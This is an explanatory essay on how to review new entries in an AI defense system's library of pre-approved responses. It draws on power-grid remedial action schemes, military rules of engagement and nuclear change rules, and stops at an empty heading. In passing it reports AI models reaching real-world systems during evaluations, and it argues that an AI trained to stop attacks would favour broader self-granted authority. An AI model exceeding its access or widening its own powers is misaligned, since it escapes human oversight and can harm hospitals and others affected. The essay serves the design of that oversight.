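# Adding New Responses to an AI Defense System's Authorized Library

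## What a response library is and what an addition changes

An AI defense system watches computers, networks or physical installations for signs of attack and acts against the attacks it finds. Some attacks unfold faster than people can confer, so the system's owners may let it take certain actions without asking first. The response library is the complete list of those actions. Each entry in the library has a trigger (the observed conditions that permit its use), an action, a scope (the systems, people and places it may affect, and for how long) and any further limits its drafters attach.

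Attackers change their methods, so a library occasionally needs new entries. Someone has to draft, test and approve each one, and a careful owner also records the change and sets an expiry date for the entry. Owners usually add an entry after an attack that the old library failed to stop. If every such addition gives the system a little more power, its authority grows without anyone having decided how much it should have in total.

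### Active shields

The most ambitious form of the idea is the active shield, a deployed defense that detects attacks and acts against them automatically, roughly as white blood cells do. It goes back to Eric Drexler's *Engines Of Creation*, a 1986 book on molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. Drexler worried about machines that copy themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey, quotes the book's warning that artificial "plants" no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could outcompete real ones and crowd the biosphere with inedible foliage. The case for an automatic defense is that a threat that multiplies leaves little time to deliberate.

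Such a defense also has to keep up with the threat. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* argues that a nanotechnological immune system would eventually need to self-replicate to cope with increasingly sophisticated replicators. The essay also records an objection from the computer scientist Bill Joy and others that such an immune system would itself be a danger. Both points can be true, because defenders would have to give their own machines the ability to self-replicate, which is what makes the replicators frightening.

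*DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, a Foresight Institute book chapter, takes the term from Drexler but proposes many shields instead of one. It addresses two risks. The first is that cheap biotechnology, robotics and eventually nanotechnology may let ever fewer people do ever more damage. The second is that the tempting remedy, a world authority with enough surveillance and weaponry to stop them all, would be a single point of failure, since whoever captured it would control everything. The chapter therefore proposes a "mutually suspicious" system of shields that monitor one another as well as the outside world. If one shield used force illegitimately, the others would combine to shut it down. Sensors would encrypt what they collect and reveal it only under pre-agreed criteria. The parties would first agree on the rules, then simulate and test them, and then all deploy at once.

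Foresight has no simple answer to the danger that one side deploys first, and it admits to "the great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover." It argues that automated surveillance and enforcement are probably coming anyway, and that if nobody attempts a shield, they will arrive without even minimal internal controls. This argument depends on automated enforcement being likely with or without a shield, and someone who thinks the world can still prevent it will read the admission as a reason to stop.

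Mutual watching also has a gap: it catches a shield that breaks the rules, but not a rule change that lets every shield do more. If all the parties, frightened by the same incident, agree to such a change, no component has gone rogue, so the others have nothing to react to. Foresight warns of a slow takeover, in which an existing power gradually extends its surveillance or military force, and the same thing could happen through amendments that every party signed.

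### Why a list

A defender that can only block things, such as connections or files, is fairly easy to trust because people can usually undo its mistakes. But it can do little about an intruder who is already inside or a compromised machine elsewhere that keeps passing the attack along.

The other extreme is an AI agent free to act as it judges best. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) calls for defensive AI that works like an immune system and contains threats "before humans even know something is wrong." An AI that acts this quickly must rely either on its own judgment or on instructions people wrote beforehand, and there are good reasons to distrust its judgment. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that over the summer of 2026 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly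 by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Those evaluations tested hacking ability, so they are limited evidence of how a defensive agent would behave, but they do show capable agents crossing into systems outside the test. Access controls around the agent therefore have to enforce the library's list, because the agent's own restraint may not hold.

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave a more general reason in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). As Martin reports the argument, attackers get a clear signal of success when the exploit works or the malware "calls home." Defenders often have no such signal, and they work on the live systems they are supposed to protect. A patch can take down a company's remote access, and a new firewall rule can break a business function, so a botched defense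 can cause the outage that the attacker wanted. Chismon concluded that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that agentic defense is not yet ready to rely on.

A response library partly meets Chismon's demand. People weigh each type of action in advance, and the system then applies their decision at machine speed, but they cannot weigh the circumstances of a particular incident. If an attack matches no entry, the system must wait for people, as it would without any special authority. The system also keeps some discretion, because software must still judge whether an entry's trigger conditions hold. "A known malicious file is present" leaves little room for interpretation, but "an AI agent is behaving suspiciously" leaves so much that the list hardly constrains the system.

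The compromise also changes when a human can refuse. Foresight points out that human enforcers provide a check that machines lack, because a soldier or police officer can refuse an illegitimate order and, since Nuremberg, has been expected to. Automated enforcement has no such check unless someone builds one in. With a response library, most of that checking has to happen when a response is added to the list.

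### Using an entry and adding one

Suppose a shared shield protects hospitals, water works and cloud providers in several countries. The case and its numbers are invented. The library holds 40 entries, and the operators add about 12 a year. An AI agent copies itself between data centers, and no entry permits a response strong enough to stop it. Afterwards, the operators ask for a 41st entry that would allow the shield to cut an affected center's outside links for up to 30 minutes when it detects an agent copying itself between data centers.

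Once that entry is in the library, software can check the trigger and cut the links within seconds. The links come back within half an hour. If the shield cuts them by mistake, it causes a temporary outage at one site, which may still be grave if a hospital keeps its patient records there.

Adding the entry is a different kind of decision because it applies to every data center within the entry's scope from then on, including in situations that nobody at the meeting foresaw. A flaw in the trigger will repeat wherever the same conditions occur, possibly at twenty sites in the same minute. But the decision rarely has to be quick. The attack that prompted it is usually over, so the operators can take weeks to debate it. Attacks are fast enough to justify letting the shield act without asking, but that doesn't justify rushing the choice of which actions it may take this way, except perhaps while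 an attack is still running.

New Business's guidance on AI agents similarly holds people responsible for deploying the software, for the permissions and safeguards they gave it, and for the consequences, even when it acts on its own. It also recommends that an organization decide who approves an agent's access, and who can stop it, before anyone connects the agent to real systems. In the example, blaming the shield is therefore no answer to a hospital that lost its records for half an hour, because a named person or body put entry 41 in the library.

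Operators can also expand what the system can do by changing an existing entry. If they raise the limit from 30 minutes to 60, or loosen the trigger from "is copying itself" to "appears to be preparing to copy itself," the library still has 41 entries, but the shield can do considerably more. It is therefore more useful to distinguish expansions, which let the system do more than it could before, from restrictions, which let it do less. A procedure that examines only new entries will miss many expansions.

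### Why a fixed library goes stale

The case against freezing a response library, so that nothing can be added to it, has become stronger in recent months. On November 24, 2026, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks," software designed for authorized attack exercises that criminals and others have turned on real targets. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, summarizes what the agency had seen since September. Compared with human attackers who lack these tools, the frameworks work faster, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. An extract in Whitehouse's *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026) describes automated attempts in quick succession across an organization's internet-facing services, which knocked some services offline and gave attackers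 a foothold in others.

A library written for human opponents becomes less effective over time under those conditions. A trigger that requires an hour's worth of suspicious logins may fire after the intruder has finished. Triggers that depend on the frameworks' noise could also stop firing, even if nobody changes them. The frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to spot for now, but the NCSC warned that this may change if future ones prioritize stealth.

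The same report, however, is weak evidence for giving defenders new powers. The agency stressed that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. On that evidence, many stale library entries need a faster trigger or a better detector, and many victims needed a patch. Operators who ask for a stronger response after an incident should first show that ordinary repairs would have failed.

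It is uncertain how long the reassuring half of that finding will last. One week later the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, a practice network with no deliberately planted flaw. That was an exercise, and the agency still gave the conventional advice to expose less to the internet and patch within hours. But a list of responses to past attacks works worst against an attacker that can get in without a known flaw.

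### Why each addition is also a danger

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the attack, drawing on Binance's incident report. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached a second engineer about a fake job, held several rounds of interviews and sent a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 they used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script against the service that signs transfers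 and emptied five internet-connected wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, says the hack was new in that the victim had AI, since no other step required a model. He lists an "over-broad deployment permission" among the conventional steps.

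The comparison with a shield is limited, because these accounts don't describe the tool as a defense system and the thieves might have reached the wallets without it. It still suggests that an intruder who gains control of a system may be able to do whatever the organization has authorized that system to do, through a channel the organization trusts. Every entry in a response library adds to what such an intruder could do. Once the operators in the example adopt entry 41, a hijacked shield can disconnect data centers in several countries, which it could not do before.

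Attackers may be able to misuse a defense system without hijacking it. If they can make a healthy data center look as though an agent is copying itself there, the system will follow its rules and cut the hospital's links.

The theft also offers an argument for adding responses. Four minutes is too short for any committee to act, but the unauthorized withdrawals lasted nearly four hours in all, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). An automatic rule that suspended withdrawals early might have saved a lot of money, but it would also have let anyone able to trigger it halt the exchange. It is therefore unsafe either to refuse every addition or to accept each one because the last attack was bad. At 12 additions a year, with no removals, the invented library would grow from 40 entries to 100 in five years, and each of the 60 additions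 would have had an incident behind it. This is authority creep, in which steps that each look small add up to more authority than the founders approved.

### Where the evidence comes from

No shield as large as the one in the example exists, and Foresight calls automated enforcement far off. The nearest public plan is probably Britain's Cyber Shield, under which the NCSC intends to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. The agency's longer-term vision, as Futurescot describes it, includes "blue" agents that detect and contain breaches at machine speed, but Chismon considers the safety of autonomous defensive action an unsolved problem.

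Evidence on how to extend a library has to come from systems that already act on responses people approved in advance. Power grids run automatic emergency schemes, though mostly against faults, which do not adapt to the defense. Security software receives new detection rules on millions of machines, where a bad rule can do damage before anyone withdraws it. Military rules of engagement set in advance when soldiers may use force, but soldiers keep some judgment about whether to use it. Some blockchains have emergency councils, small groups that can change the software at short notice, but these councils protect money, and their members are people who can be questioned afterwards. Emergency law is the furthest from the technology, but it has the longest record of governments taking powers for one crisis and keeping them for the next.

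## How power grids add automatic emergency responses

Suppose two transmission lines connect a large power station to a city, and neither can carry the station's full output alone. If a storm brings down one line, the other may overload before anyone in the control room can react. To prevent this, the owners can install a remedial action scheme, which is equipment that monitors both lines and cuts the station's output as soon as one fails. It closely resembles an entry in a response library because people decide its trigger (the loss of a line), action (reducing generation) and scope (one station) in advance.

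Other schemes cut off customers or reroute power through the network. Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* counts about 552 schemes in North America, 282 of them in the West, using figures from 2016 and earlier.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules for these schemes, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves those rules. The current standard, *Remedial Action Schemes* (PRC-012-2), took effect on January 1, 2021, and covers a scheme from proposal to retirement. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a briefing from the Texas grid's reliability body, still listed it in August 2026, with no successor among the coming standards. The standard also applies in parts of Canada, including Nova Scotia, where the regulator NSUARB lists it as in force since April 2021.

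### Two schemes in the 2011 blackout

On the afternoon of September 8, 2011, a 500-kilovolt line in Arizona failed. The grid should have withstood losing one line, and it had withstood losing this one that July. This time the power shifted onto weaker lines and transformers, which began to disconnect automatically. Within 11 minutes, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California had lost electricity. FERC and NERC (2012) jointly investigated and mainly blamed poor planning and operators' limited awareness of conditions outside their own networks. But two automatic schemes made the blackout much larger.

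One of these schemes protected a transformer at El Centro, in California's Imperial Valley, from overload. It disconnected more than 400 megawatts of generation and then a major line, although the transformer was at only 38% of its normal rating and its own overload protection would not have acted below 178%. The scheme operated as designed, at the settings its owner had prescribed. The original reasons for it had largely disappeared because the local utility had added a second transformer and engineers had rebuilt another part of the network. It stayed active because the western region classed it as local and did not periodically review local schemes. In the investigators' simulation, only the Imperial Irrigation District lost power when the scheme cut the line but left the generators running.

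The other scheme was at the San Onofre nuclear plant, between Los Angeles and San Diego. If too much power flowed south for too long, the scheme cut all five lines to San Diego at once. Its owner, Southern California Edison, had classified it as a "Safety Net" for extreme events and believed this excused the company from studying its effects. When the scheme operated, both of the plant's generating units shut down, and San Diego and Baja California lost power. The simulation suggests that both areas would have kept their power if the scheme had not operated.

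Both schemes met NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme, but they had escaped review because the western region used a narrower definition until October 2011, which left out local schemes and safety nets. Operators of a response library could make the same mistake by classifying a new response as a "setting" or a "backup." Whether a response needs review should therefore depend on what it can do.

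### Approval before installation

Under the first of PRC-012-2's nine requirements, an owner must send documents to the reliability coordinator, the body that oversees the grid across a wide area, before installing a scheme, changing how it functions or retiring it. The documents describe the conditions that set off the scheme, what it then does, its logic and settings, and the studies showing that its action works. They also cover possible conflicts with other schemes and, for most schemes, what would happen if a faulty part set the scheme off. An owner changing a scheme must describe how it works before and after the change, and an owner retiring one must explain why the grid no longer needs it.

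The coordinator then has four full calendar months to review the scheme and reply in writing, unless the two sides agree on another schedule. It works through a checklist but can ask about anything relevant to reliability. It may invite other experts, though they have no say in the decision.

Third, the owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator has found. If the two disagree about whether a problem remains, the coordinator decides. A scheme that crosses several coordinators' areas needs approval from each. NERC grades a coordinator's late review by how many days late it is, but it puts an owner who skips the approval in the most severe class of violation.

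Bonneville, a utility in the Northwest, objected to the four-month limit. It told FERC that western reviews took two weeks and asked for a limit of four weeks. FERC kept the longer limit in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), the order that approved PRC-012-2, because it wanted one rule for the whole continent and the parties could still agree to move faster. So the limit doesn't measure how long a competent review has to take.

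NERC chose the reliability coordinator as reviewer for two reasons. It has the widest view of the grid, including problems in neighboring areas, so it can best spot schemes that would interfere with each other. It is also less likely to have a stake in a particular scheme, whereas the companies and planners who work on one often do business together. Earlier rules gave the job to regional bodies, but as Henneberg and Erwin explain, these bodies also audit the companies in their regions, which created a possible conflict of interest.

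The 2011 blackout supports the first reason. Some of the affected operators could see only one or two points outside their own networks, so even a careful owner might have missed how its scheme would affect a neighbor. The operators of a shared AI shield would have a similar problem if each knew only its own hospitals or data centers. However, the coordinator judges the scheme largely from studies that the owner supplies, so it is not fully independent and the owner does much of the verification.

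### Which changes need approval

An owner needs approval for any "functional modification" of a scheme, which NERC defines as a change to the conditions the scheme monitors, its actions, its logic (beyond correcting errors), its hardware (beyond like-for-like replacement) or the number of backup components. In the example of the power station, if someone later connected a new group of customers partway along one of the lines, there would be three line sections to monitor, and adding the third to the scheme would be a functional modification. The owner would not need approval to replace an old relay, the device that detects a fault, with a modern one that does the same job, unless the owner also used the new relay to add logic.

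The standard is much less strict about thresholds. If a scheme arms itself when two lines together carry more than 500 megawatts, the owner can lower that figure to 450 without approval, provided nothing else changes. The owner of a scheme that cuts off customers when a line's current exceeds 1,000 amps can likewise raise the threshold to 1,100. The standard exempts both changes, even though the first makes a scheme ready to act in more situations and the second makes it cut off customers in fewer.

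This saves engineers from seeking approval for every small adjustment, but thresholds can matter a great deal. In 2011, protective relays on two transformers in the Coachella Valley were set to disconnect them at 127% of their normal rating. After the Arizona line failed, the transformers' load rose to about 130%, and both disconnected within 40 seconds, which started the cascade. FERC and NERC point to a guideline that would have put the threshold at 150% or higher, which might have given operators time to intervene. These were ordinary relays, not a remedial action scheme, but their threshold also determined when an automatic response began.

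A response library should therefore not copy this exemption. With it, operators could loosen a trigger a little after each incident without ever needing approval.

### If the scheme fires by mistake

Engineers want a scheme to act whenever the grid needs it (which NERC calls dependability) and at no other time (security). Owners tend to think about dependability because they install a scheme to deal with a particular danger, but the most important test in PRC-012-2 concerns security.

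The test covers the case where one component malfunctions and triggers the scheme when nothing is wrong. The grid must then remain stable, failures must not cascade, equipment must stay within its rated limits, and voltages must stay within acceptable bounds during and after the disturbance. The reliability coordinator checks all this before approval, and the planning coordinator, which is responsible for longer-term studies of the grid, checks it again at least every five years.

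The San Onofre scheme, which was meant to limit blackouts, shows why the test is needed. FERC and NERC simulated it activating on a day with no outages or overloads. They found that voltage would probably collapse if San Diego was using more than 3,500 megawatts, as it had for 851 hours in 2010. So during about 10% of that year, a false activation could have caused a blackout. FERC and NERC urged the owner to check the danger promptly and consider switching the scheme off in the meantime, since they believed the grid could manage without it.

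PRC-012-2 applies the test even to "safety net" schemes, which are built for extreme events. An owner can also pass by designing the scheme so that no single component can set it off. Henneberg and Erwin mention voting, in which two of three components must agree before the scheme acts.

Requiring two of three controllers to agree guards against both missed emergencies and false firings, while adding a backup that can act alone makes false firings more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each controller has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance of firing for no reason, and that controllers fail independently. With two controllers, either of which can act alone, the chance of missing the emergency falls to 0.01%, but the chance of a false firing rises to about 2%. With three controllers and a two-vote rule, both chances are about 0.03%.

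Some schemes can do too little harm to justify this effort. The reliability coordinator may designate a scheme as "limited impact" if neither a false firing nor a failure to act could cause or contribute to cascading failures, instability, voltage collapse or a similar breakdown of the wider grid. A scheme that sheds a little generation to relieve one line might qualify. A limited-impact scheme still needs approval and a five-year evaluation, but it is exempt from the single-component tests, and its owner must test it every 12 years instead of every six.

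Bonneville and the transmission company ITC wanted NERC to formally define "limited impact" in its glossary. FERC declined because schemes vary so widely and only this standard uses the term. A larger weakness may be that NERC automatically gave the lighter status to existing schemes that the western region had classed as local. The western criteria that NERC quotes considered only the harm if a scheme failed to operate, but the El Centro scheme, which the region had classed as local, caused harm by operating.

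The five-year evaluation should catch such cases because it has to consider both kinds of failure. But Coyne gives January 1, 2026 as the deadline for the first evaluation of existing schemes, more than 14 years after the blackout. A response library could avoid that delay by requiring every old entry to requalify for any lighter treatment.

### Checks after approval

The periodic evaluation also covers whether a scheme still deals with the problem it was built for and whether it conflicts with other schemes. It normally ends with a decision to keep, change or retire the scheme. NERC requires these evaluations because the grid changes even when the scheme does not. If a scheme cuts off a particular district and the district grows, the same action will disconnect more people and may eventually cut too much load. Similarly, if more hospitals moved their records to a data center, the AI shield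 would affect more of them by cutting the center's outside links. Nobody would have amended the library entry, so a procedure that examined only amendments would miss the change.

When a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should have, the owner has 120 days to take part in an analysis. It covers four questions: whether the right conditions triggered the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether its action helped, and whether it had harmful side effects. In 2011 the El Centro scheme responded as designed but had harmful side effects, which a check of the equipment alone would have missed. The owner must send the results to the coordinator if they reveal a deficiency. Otherwise it can keep them on file, so no one else may notice if an owner judges its own scheme too leniently.

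Once someone finds a deficiency, the owner has six months to submit a corrective action plan, which it must then carry out. The standard sets no general deadline for finishing the work, because each plan has its own timetable. If the plan would change how the scheme functions, the owner must get the coordinator's approval again. This provision is probably the most relevant to authority creep. An incident may give the owner a good reason to ask for a stronger scheme, but the owner must still show everything normally required for approval.

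Owners must also test each scheme in operation to find hidden faults before an emergency. They can test it as a whole or in segments, and they may count a correct response to a real event as a test of the parts involved. The first round of tests for schemes outside the limited-impact class is due by January 1, 2027.

Finally, the coordinator updates a database of all schemes in its area at least once a year. The database lists each scheme's owner, purpose, triggering conditions, actions, and dates of approval and latest evaluation. A neighboring company can use it to check whether another company's scheme could affect its own system. But the database need not include detailed settings, so a neighbor might not learn that an owner had lowered a threshold from 500 to 450 megawatts.

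### How far the comparison holds

Much of this procedure could work for an AI defense system. An owner could propose a response, a body with a wider view could approve it, and both could ask what would happen if the response fired by mistake. But grid engineers know the physics of their system and can simulate a scheme before they install it, which gives them a large advantage over the operators of an AI defense system.

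Even so, their simulations can be wrong. After the 2011 blackout, San Diego's utility simulated the event with existing models, which predicted that the city's grid would survive once it separated from its neighbors, but the real grid had collapsed. FERC and NERC came much closer to the real event only after they added details such as which generators had shut down. They also found that two of the western region's models had values for an electrical property of the Coachella Valley transformers that differed by a factor of two. People who simulate attacks on hospitals and cloud providers have far less settled science, so they should expect larger errors.

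Attackers, unlike storms and worn-out relays, can also study a scheme and look for ways to set it off. The mistaken-firing test covers one broken component at a time, and voting works best when components fail independently. An attacker who can feed the same false reading to all three controllers will control the result of every vote. A shield therefore needs a harsher version of the test, in which all the evidence for a trigger is false and the response fires everywhere it can.

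This process is also far too slow for adding responses while an attack is spreading. Operators could not wait four months, or even the two weeks that Bonneville considered normal, so they would need a faster procedure.

Grid schemes also have no expiry date. MISO, a grid operator, proposed requiring owners to renew each scheme every five years. FERC saw no reliability reason for this, since the evaluation already leads the owner to keep, fix or retire the scheme. That is reasonable on a grid, where removing a needed scheme can cause a blackout, and it fits with the rule that owners need approval even to retire one. For a shield, requiring approval to retire an entry would make it as hard to take power away as to add it. Without an expiry date, an outdated entry would also stay in force if a review came late or missed something, instead of lapsing.

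PRC-012-2 also puts no limit on the number of schemes or on how much they can do in total. According to NERC, an owner may install one for an economic or operational advantage. The reviewer checks whether each scheme is safe alongside the others, but an owner can keep adding schemes as long as each one passes that check.

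## Proposing a response and sorting it by the authority it adds

On the power grid, the company that owns a remedial action scheme also proposes it. Proposals for a shared defense system could come from its operators, incident investigators, the hospitals and companies whose systems it can affect, or the AI that runs it. Whoever drafts an entry sets its initial trigger and limits, and reviewers usually amend a draft rather than start again.

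### Who should propose

Operators know best what the shield can do, which entries fire too late and which attacks nearly succeeded. But they take the blame when an attack gets through, while somebody else's patients or customers suffer when a broad entry disconnects the wrong site. So they will tend to ask for loose triggers and long time limits.

Investigators know one incident in great detail, so their drafts may fit that attack too closely. They gain little from a more powerful shield, although a report that proposes a new defense may look more useful than one that recommends a patch. They can also propose restrictions, as FERC and NERC did in 2012 when they suggested switching off the San Onofre scheme.

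A hospital knows things about an outage that the operators may not, such as which clinic would have to stop treating patients. But it also has an interest in exempting itself, and a cloud provider might favor a trigger that its competitors' systems are more likely to meet. Outsiders like these might otherwise first hear of an entry when it cuts them off, so the operators should show them drafts early. Outsiders should also be able to propose restrictions at any time.

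The AI can read every sensor record, compare an attack with all 40 existing entries and produce a draft in minutes. It could also list situations in which a proposed trigger would fire by mistake, a tedious task that people tend to skimp on. A draft has no effect until someone approves it, so letting the AI write one doesn't expand what the shield is allowed to do.

Letting the AI approve entries, rather than only propose them, creates problems even if it has no wish for power. If its developers trained it to stop attacks, a broader entry will usually score better, because that measure leaves out most of the harm from false alarms. An intruder who hijacked the AI could also approve whatever permissions they needed. And a hospital cannot hold an AI accountable for the result.

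An AI that drafts responses could produce more proposals than people can read, or a trigger so intricate that no reviewer sees what it allows. A sensible rule would require a named person to adopt each AI draft, vouch for it and disclose how it was written. The draft should also list the new things the shield could do if the entry were approved.

### What a proposal should contain

Security teams already write down responses in advance, in playbooks. In *How Ready is Your Ready?* (2022), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues tested how well people write them. Twelve employees of two organizations each wrote two playbooks, one for an attacker guessing passwords and one for an attacker using a stolen password. They used two standard design methods and averaged 33 to 42 minutes per playbook. Experts judged 11 of the 24 playbooks not detailed enough for real use.

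Ten of the 12 writers considered the trigger the most important step in one of the methods, yet all of them described it in five words or fewer. Seven playbooks left out necessary steps, such as checking whether an alert was a false alarm. Four relied too heavily on automation. Several, for example, automatically disabled accounts during a password-guessing attack, which could lock out the administrators responding to it.

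The researchers then tried two of the best playbooks in surprise exercises at one of the organizations. In the first, two experienced employees traced the attack within an hour of noticing it, but they filled gaps in the playbook using their own knowledge. A junior colleague overlooked the alert at least 19 times and took 14 days to notice the attack. After the staff added detailed instructions and introduced mentoring, two junior employees handled the third exercise in 90 and 104 minutes.

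This second study had only five participants, so the times alone prove little. But gaps like those in the playbooks would be a problem in a library entry, because ordinary software cannot fill them as an expert would, and an AI would fill them with its own judgment, which the library is supposed to limit.

Stevens and colleagues also recommend that playbooks state the intent behind each task. For a shield, a stated purpose helps reviewers notice when an entry allows more than it needs, but that purpose should never authorize an action the entry doesn't list. The study also suggests that a proposal should name any new equipment it requires. One employee built the alert display for the playbooks within an hour, but purchasing and internal approvals had first taken three weeks.

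Software can read a playbook written in a common format. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, published in 2023 by the standards organization OASIS, defines such a format, with fields for the steps to carry out, the systems they act on, an expiry time, digital signatures and an impact score from 0 to 100.

The format would be a useful starting point for a response library, but it is too permissive to serve as the library's rules. The expiry time, signatures and impact score are all optional, and a playbook without an expiry time stays valid indefinitely. The impact score is the producer's subjective judgment. The main properties include no field for a trigger, so the writer has to put the triggering conditions in the description or among the steps. OASIS also lets each implementation decide how to handle a playbook its creator has revoked. A library would have to make the important fields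 compulsory and block revoked entries.

A complete proposal should state the trigger, action, scope and time limit, and whether the effects are reversible. It should describe the harm if the shield uses the entry wrongly, explain why existing entries are not enough, and give the evidence. It should also name an owner and an expiry date. The table applies these requirements to entry 41, an invented example.

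| Part of the proposal | Entry 41: temporary isolation of a data center |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep an AI agent from spreading out of a data center until people can take over. |
| Trigger | Within five minutes, two sensors run by different organizations both record an agent sending a working copy of itself to another data center and the copy starting there. Transfers that the center registered in advance do not count. |
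| Action | Block all traffic between the center and the outside, except one channel for the people handling the incident. The shield may not shut down machines, delete data or change anything else inside the center. |
| Scope | The center that the agent is copying itself from, if its owner has joined the shield. No more than three centers at once. |
| Time limit | 30 minutes. A timer in the center's own equipment restores the links even if the shield fails. A second block at the same center within 24 hours needs a person's approval. |
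| Reversibility | Traffic resumes when the block ends. Nobody can undo the consequences of the interruption, such as delayed treatment. |
| Harm if used wrongly | A hospital may lose access to patient records for 30 minutes. An attacker who fakes both sensor readings could disconnect three centers, then three others when those links return. |
| Existing alternatives | Entry 12 suspends an account and entry 27 blocks listed addresses, but the agent switched accounts and addresses within a minute. A patch would not have stopped the copies already running. |
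| Evidence | Sensor records from the four centers that the agent copied itself from. In a replay, the trigger fired at all four. In a year of ordinary traffic it fired once, on a backup job, so the drafters excluded registered transfers. |
| Owner | The shield's director of operations, by name, who answers for the entry and reviews every use. |
| Expiry date | 12 months after approval, unless the approvers renew it. |

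Reviewers should notice that the draft's exception for registered transfers prevents a known false alarm but also lets an intruder who can register a transfer escape detection. Proposers are likely to understate the harm, so the hospitals and companies within the entry's scope should help describe it.

### How much review a change needs

The amount of review a change gets should depend on how much authority it adds. If every change needed the same full review, operators would wait weeks to correct a mistyped address and would soon look for ways around the process.

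One way to measure added authority is to treat the shield's authority as a set of permitted cases, each combining a situation, an action, a target and a duration. Let A be the set before the change and B the set after it. If every case in B is also in A, the shield can do nothing new. If B contains any case that A lacks, the change is an expansion, however many other cases it removes. A proposer therefore can't use a tighter limit in one place to offset a looser one elsewhere.

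Changes then fall into five classes:

- A restriction removes permitted cases and adds none.
- A correction makes the software or wording match what the approvers already authorized.
- A new trigger allows an existing action in situations where it was previously forbidden.
- A wider scope lets the action affect more systems or people, or last longer.
- A new kind of action lets the shield do something that no entry allowed before.

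Corrections can still have large effects. If a fault had prevented the shield from detecting attacks at one cloud provider, repairing the fault would make the shield act there for the first time. The approvers had already authorized this, so the repair requires no new authority, but someone should test it.

The last three classes are expansions and should normally get increasingly thorough review in the order listed. Reviewers already know what an action does to a site when only its trigger changes, but they may have no experience with a new action. They should review a change more thoroughly than its class normally requires if its worst plausible outcome is severe. For example, a loose trigger for disconnecting hospitals can do more harm than a new power to send warning messages.

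### Permissions from above, restrictions from below

The US military already treats permissions and restrictions differently. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for military lawyers, describes how commanders adapt the standing rules of 2005 to a mission through "supplemental measures." Some measures require approval from the president, the secretary of defense or a combatant commander (a senior officer below them). These generally permit a weapon, tactic or operation that is otherwise restricted. Lower commanders can approve only measures that add restrictions.

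A lower commander who wants more authority must therefore ask for it, but can tighten the rules without asking. If the secretary of defense approved the original rules, the commander must report the change up the chain of command.

A shield could work in much the same way. An operator on duty could narrow or suspend an entry immediately and report the change, but could not widen one alone. Reporting matters because restrictions can also be dangerous. An intruder might suspend entry 41 just before releasing an agent, and operators elsewhere would need to know that the protection is gone.

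The comparison fails in two ways. First, under the standing rules, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic, with reasonable force, unless a measure restricts it, while a response library forbids whatever it doesn't list. Second, supplemental measures never limit a unit's right to defend itself against a hostile act or "hostile intent." If a shield had a similar exception, it could take unlisted actions whenever it judged that someone intended to attack, and the library would no longer limit it.

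The rules also show how much a new trigger can matter. US forces normally need to see a hostile act or signs of hostile intent before they use force in self-defense. Once an authorized official declares a group hostile, they may attack its members for belonging to it, unless those members are surrendering or out of action through sickness or wounds. A similar change for a shield would be to go from isolating centers where an agent was copying itself to isolating every center that ran a particular company's agent. The action would be the same, but the new trigger would deserve the most thorough review available.

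### Changes a nuclear plant can make by itself

American nuclear plants sort changes by their effect on safety. As of July 9, 2026, the federal regulation *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) lets a plant's operator change the facility or its procedures without prior approval if the change passes eight tests.

Four of the tests are whether the change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident, or of a malfunction in important safety equipment, that the plant's safety report has already analyzed. Two more are whether it could cause a different type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result. The seventh covers the design limits of the barriers that contain radioactive material, and the eighth covers changes to the methods of safety analysis. If the answer to any test is yes, or if the change would alter the technical specifications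 in the plant's license, the operator needs a license amendment before making it.

These tests would be useful for a shield because they concern what a change could cause. Reviewers could ask whether the change makes a wrongful disconnection more likely or more harmful, and whether it creates a type of harm they haven't considered. The eighth test is easy to overlook, but operators who replaced the method for counting false alarms could make a dangerous entry look safe without changing the entry itself.

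But the plant's operator applies the tests itself. It must record its reasons in writing and send the regulator a summary at least every 24 months, so the regulator may not learn of a mistaken judgment until long after the change. People can also disagree about what counts as "minimal." The earlier rule, which Federal Register (1998) reproduces, was stricter because it required approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased" at all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) amended that rule.

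The older wording is probably better for a shield. A strict test can overwhelm reviewers at a plant with a lot of equipment, but the shield in the example adds only about 12 entries a year, so its operators can send every expansion to someone else for approval and reserve the quicker route for restrictions and corrections.

### Approving future changes in advance

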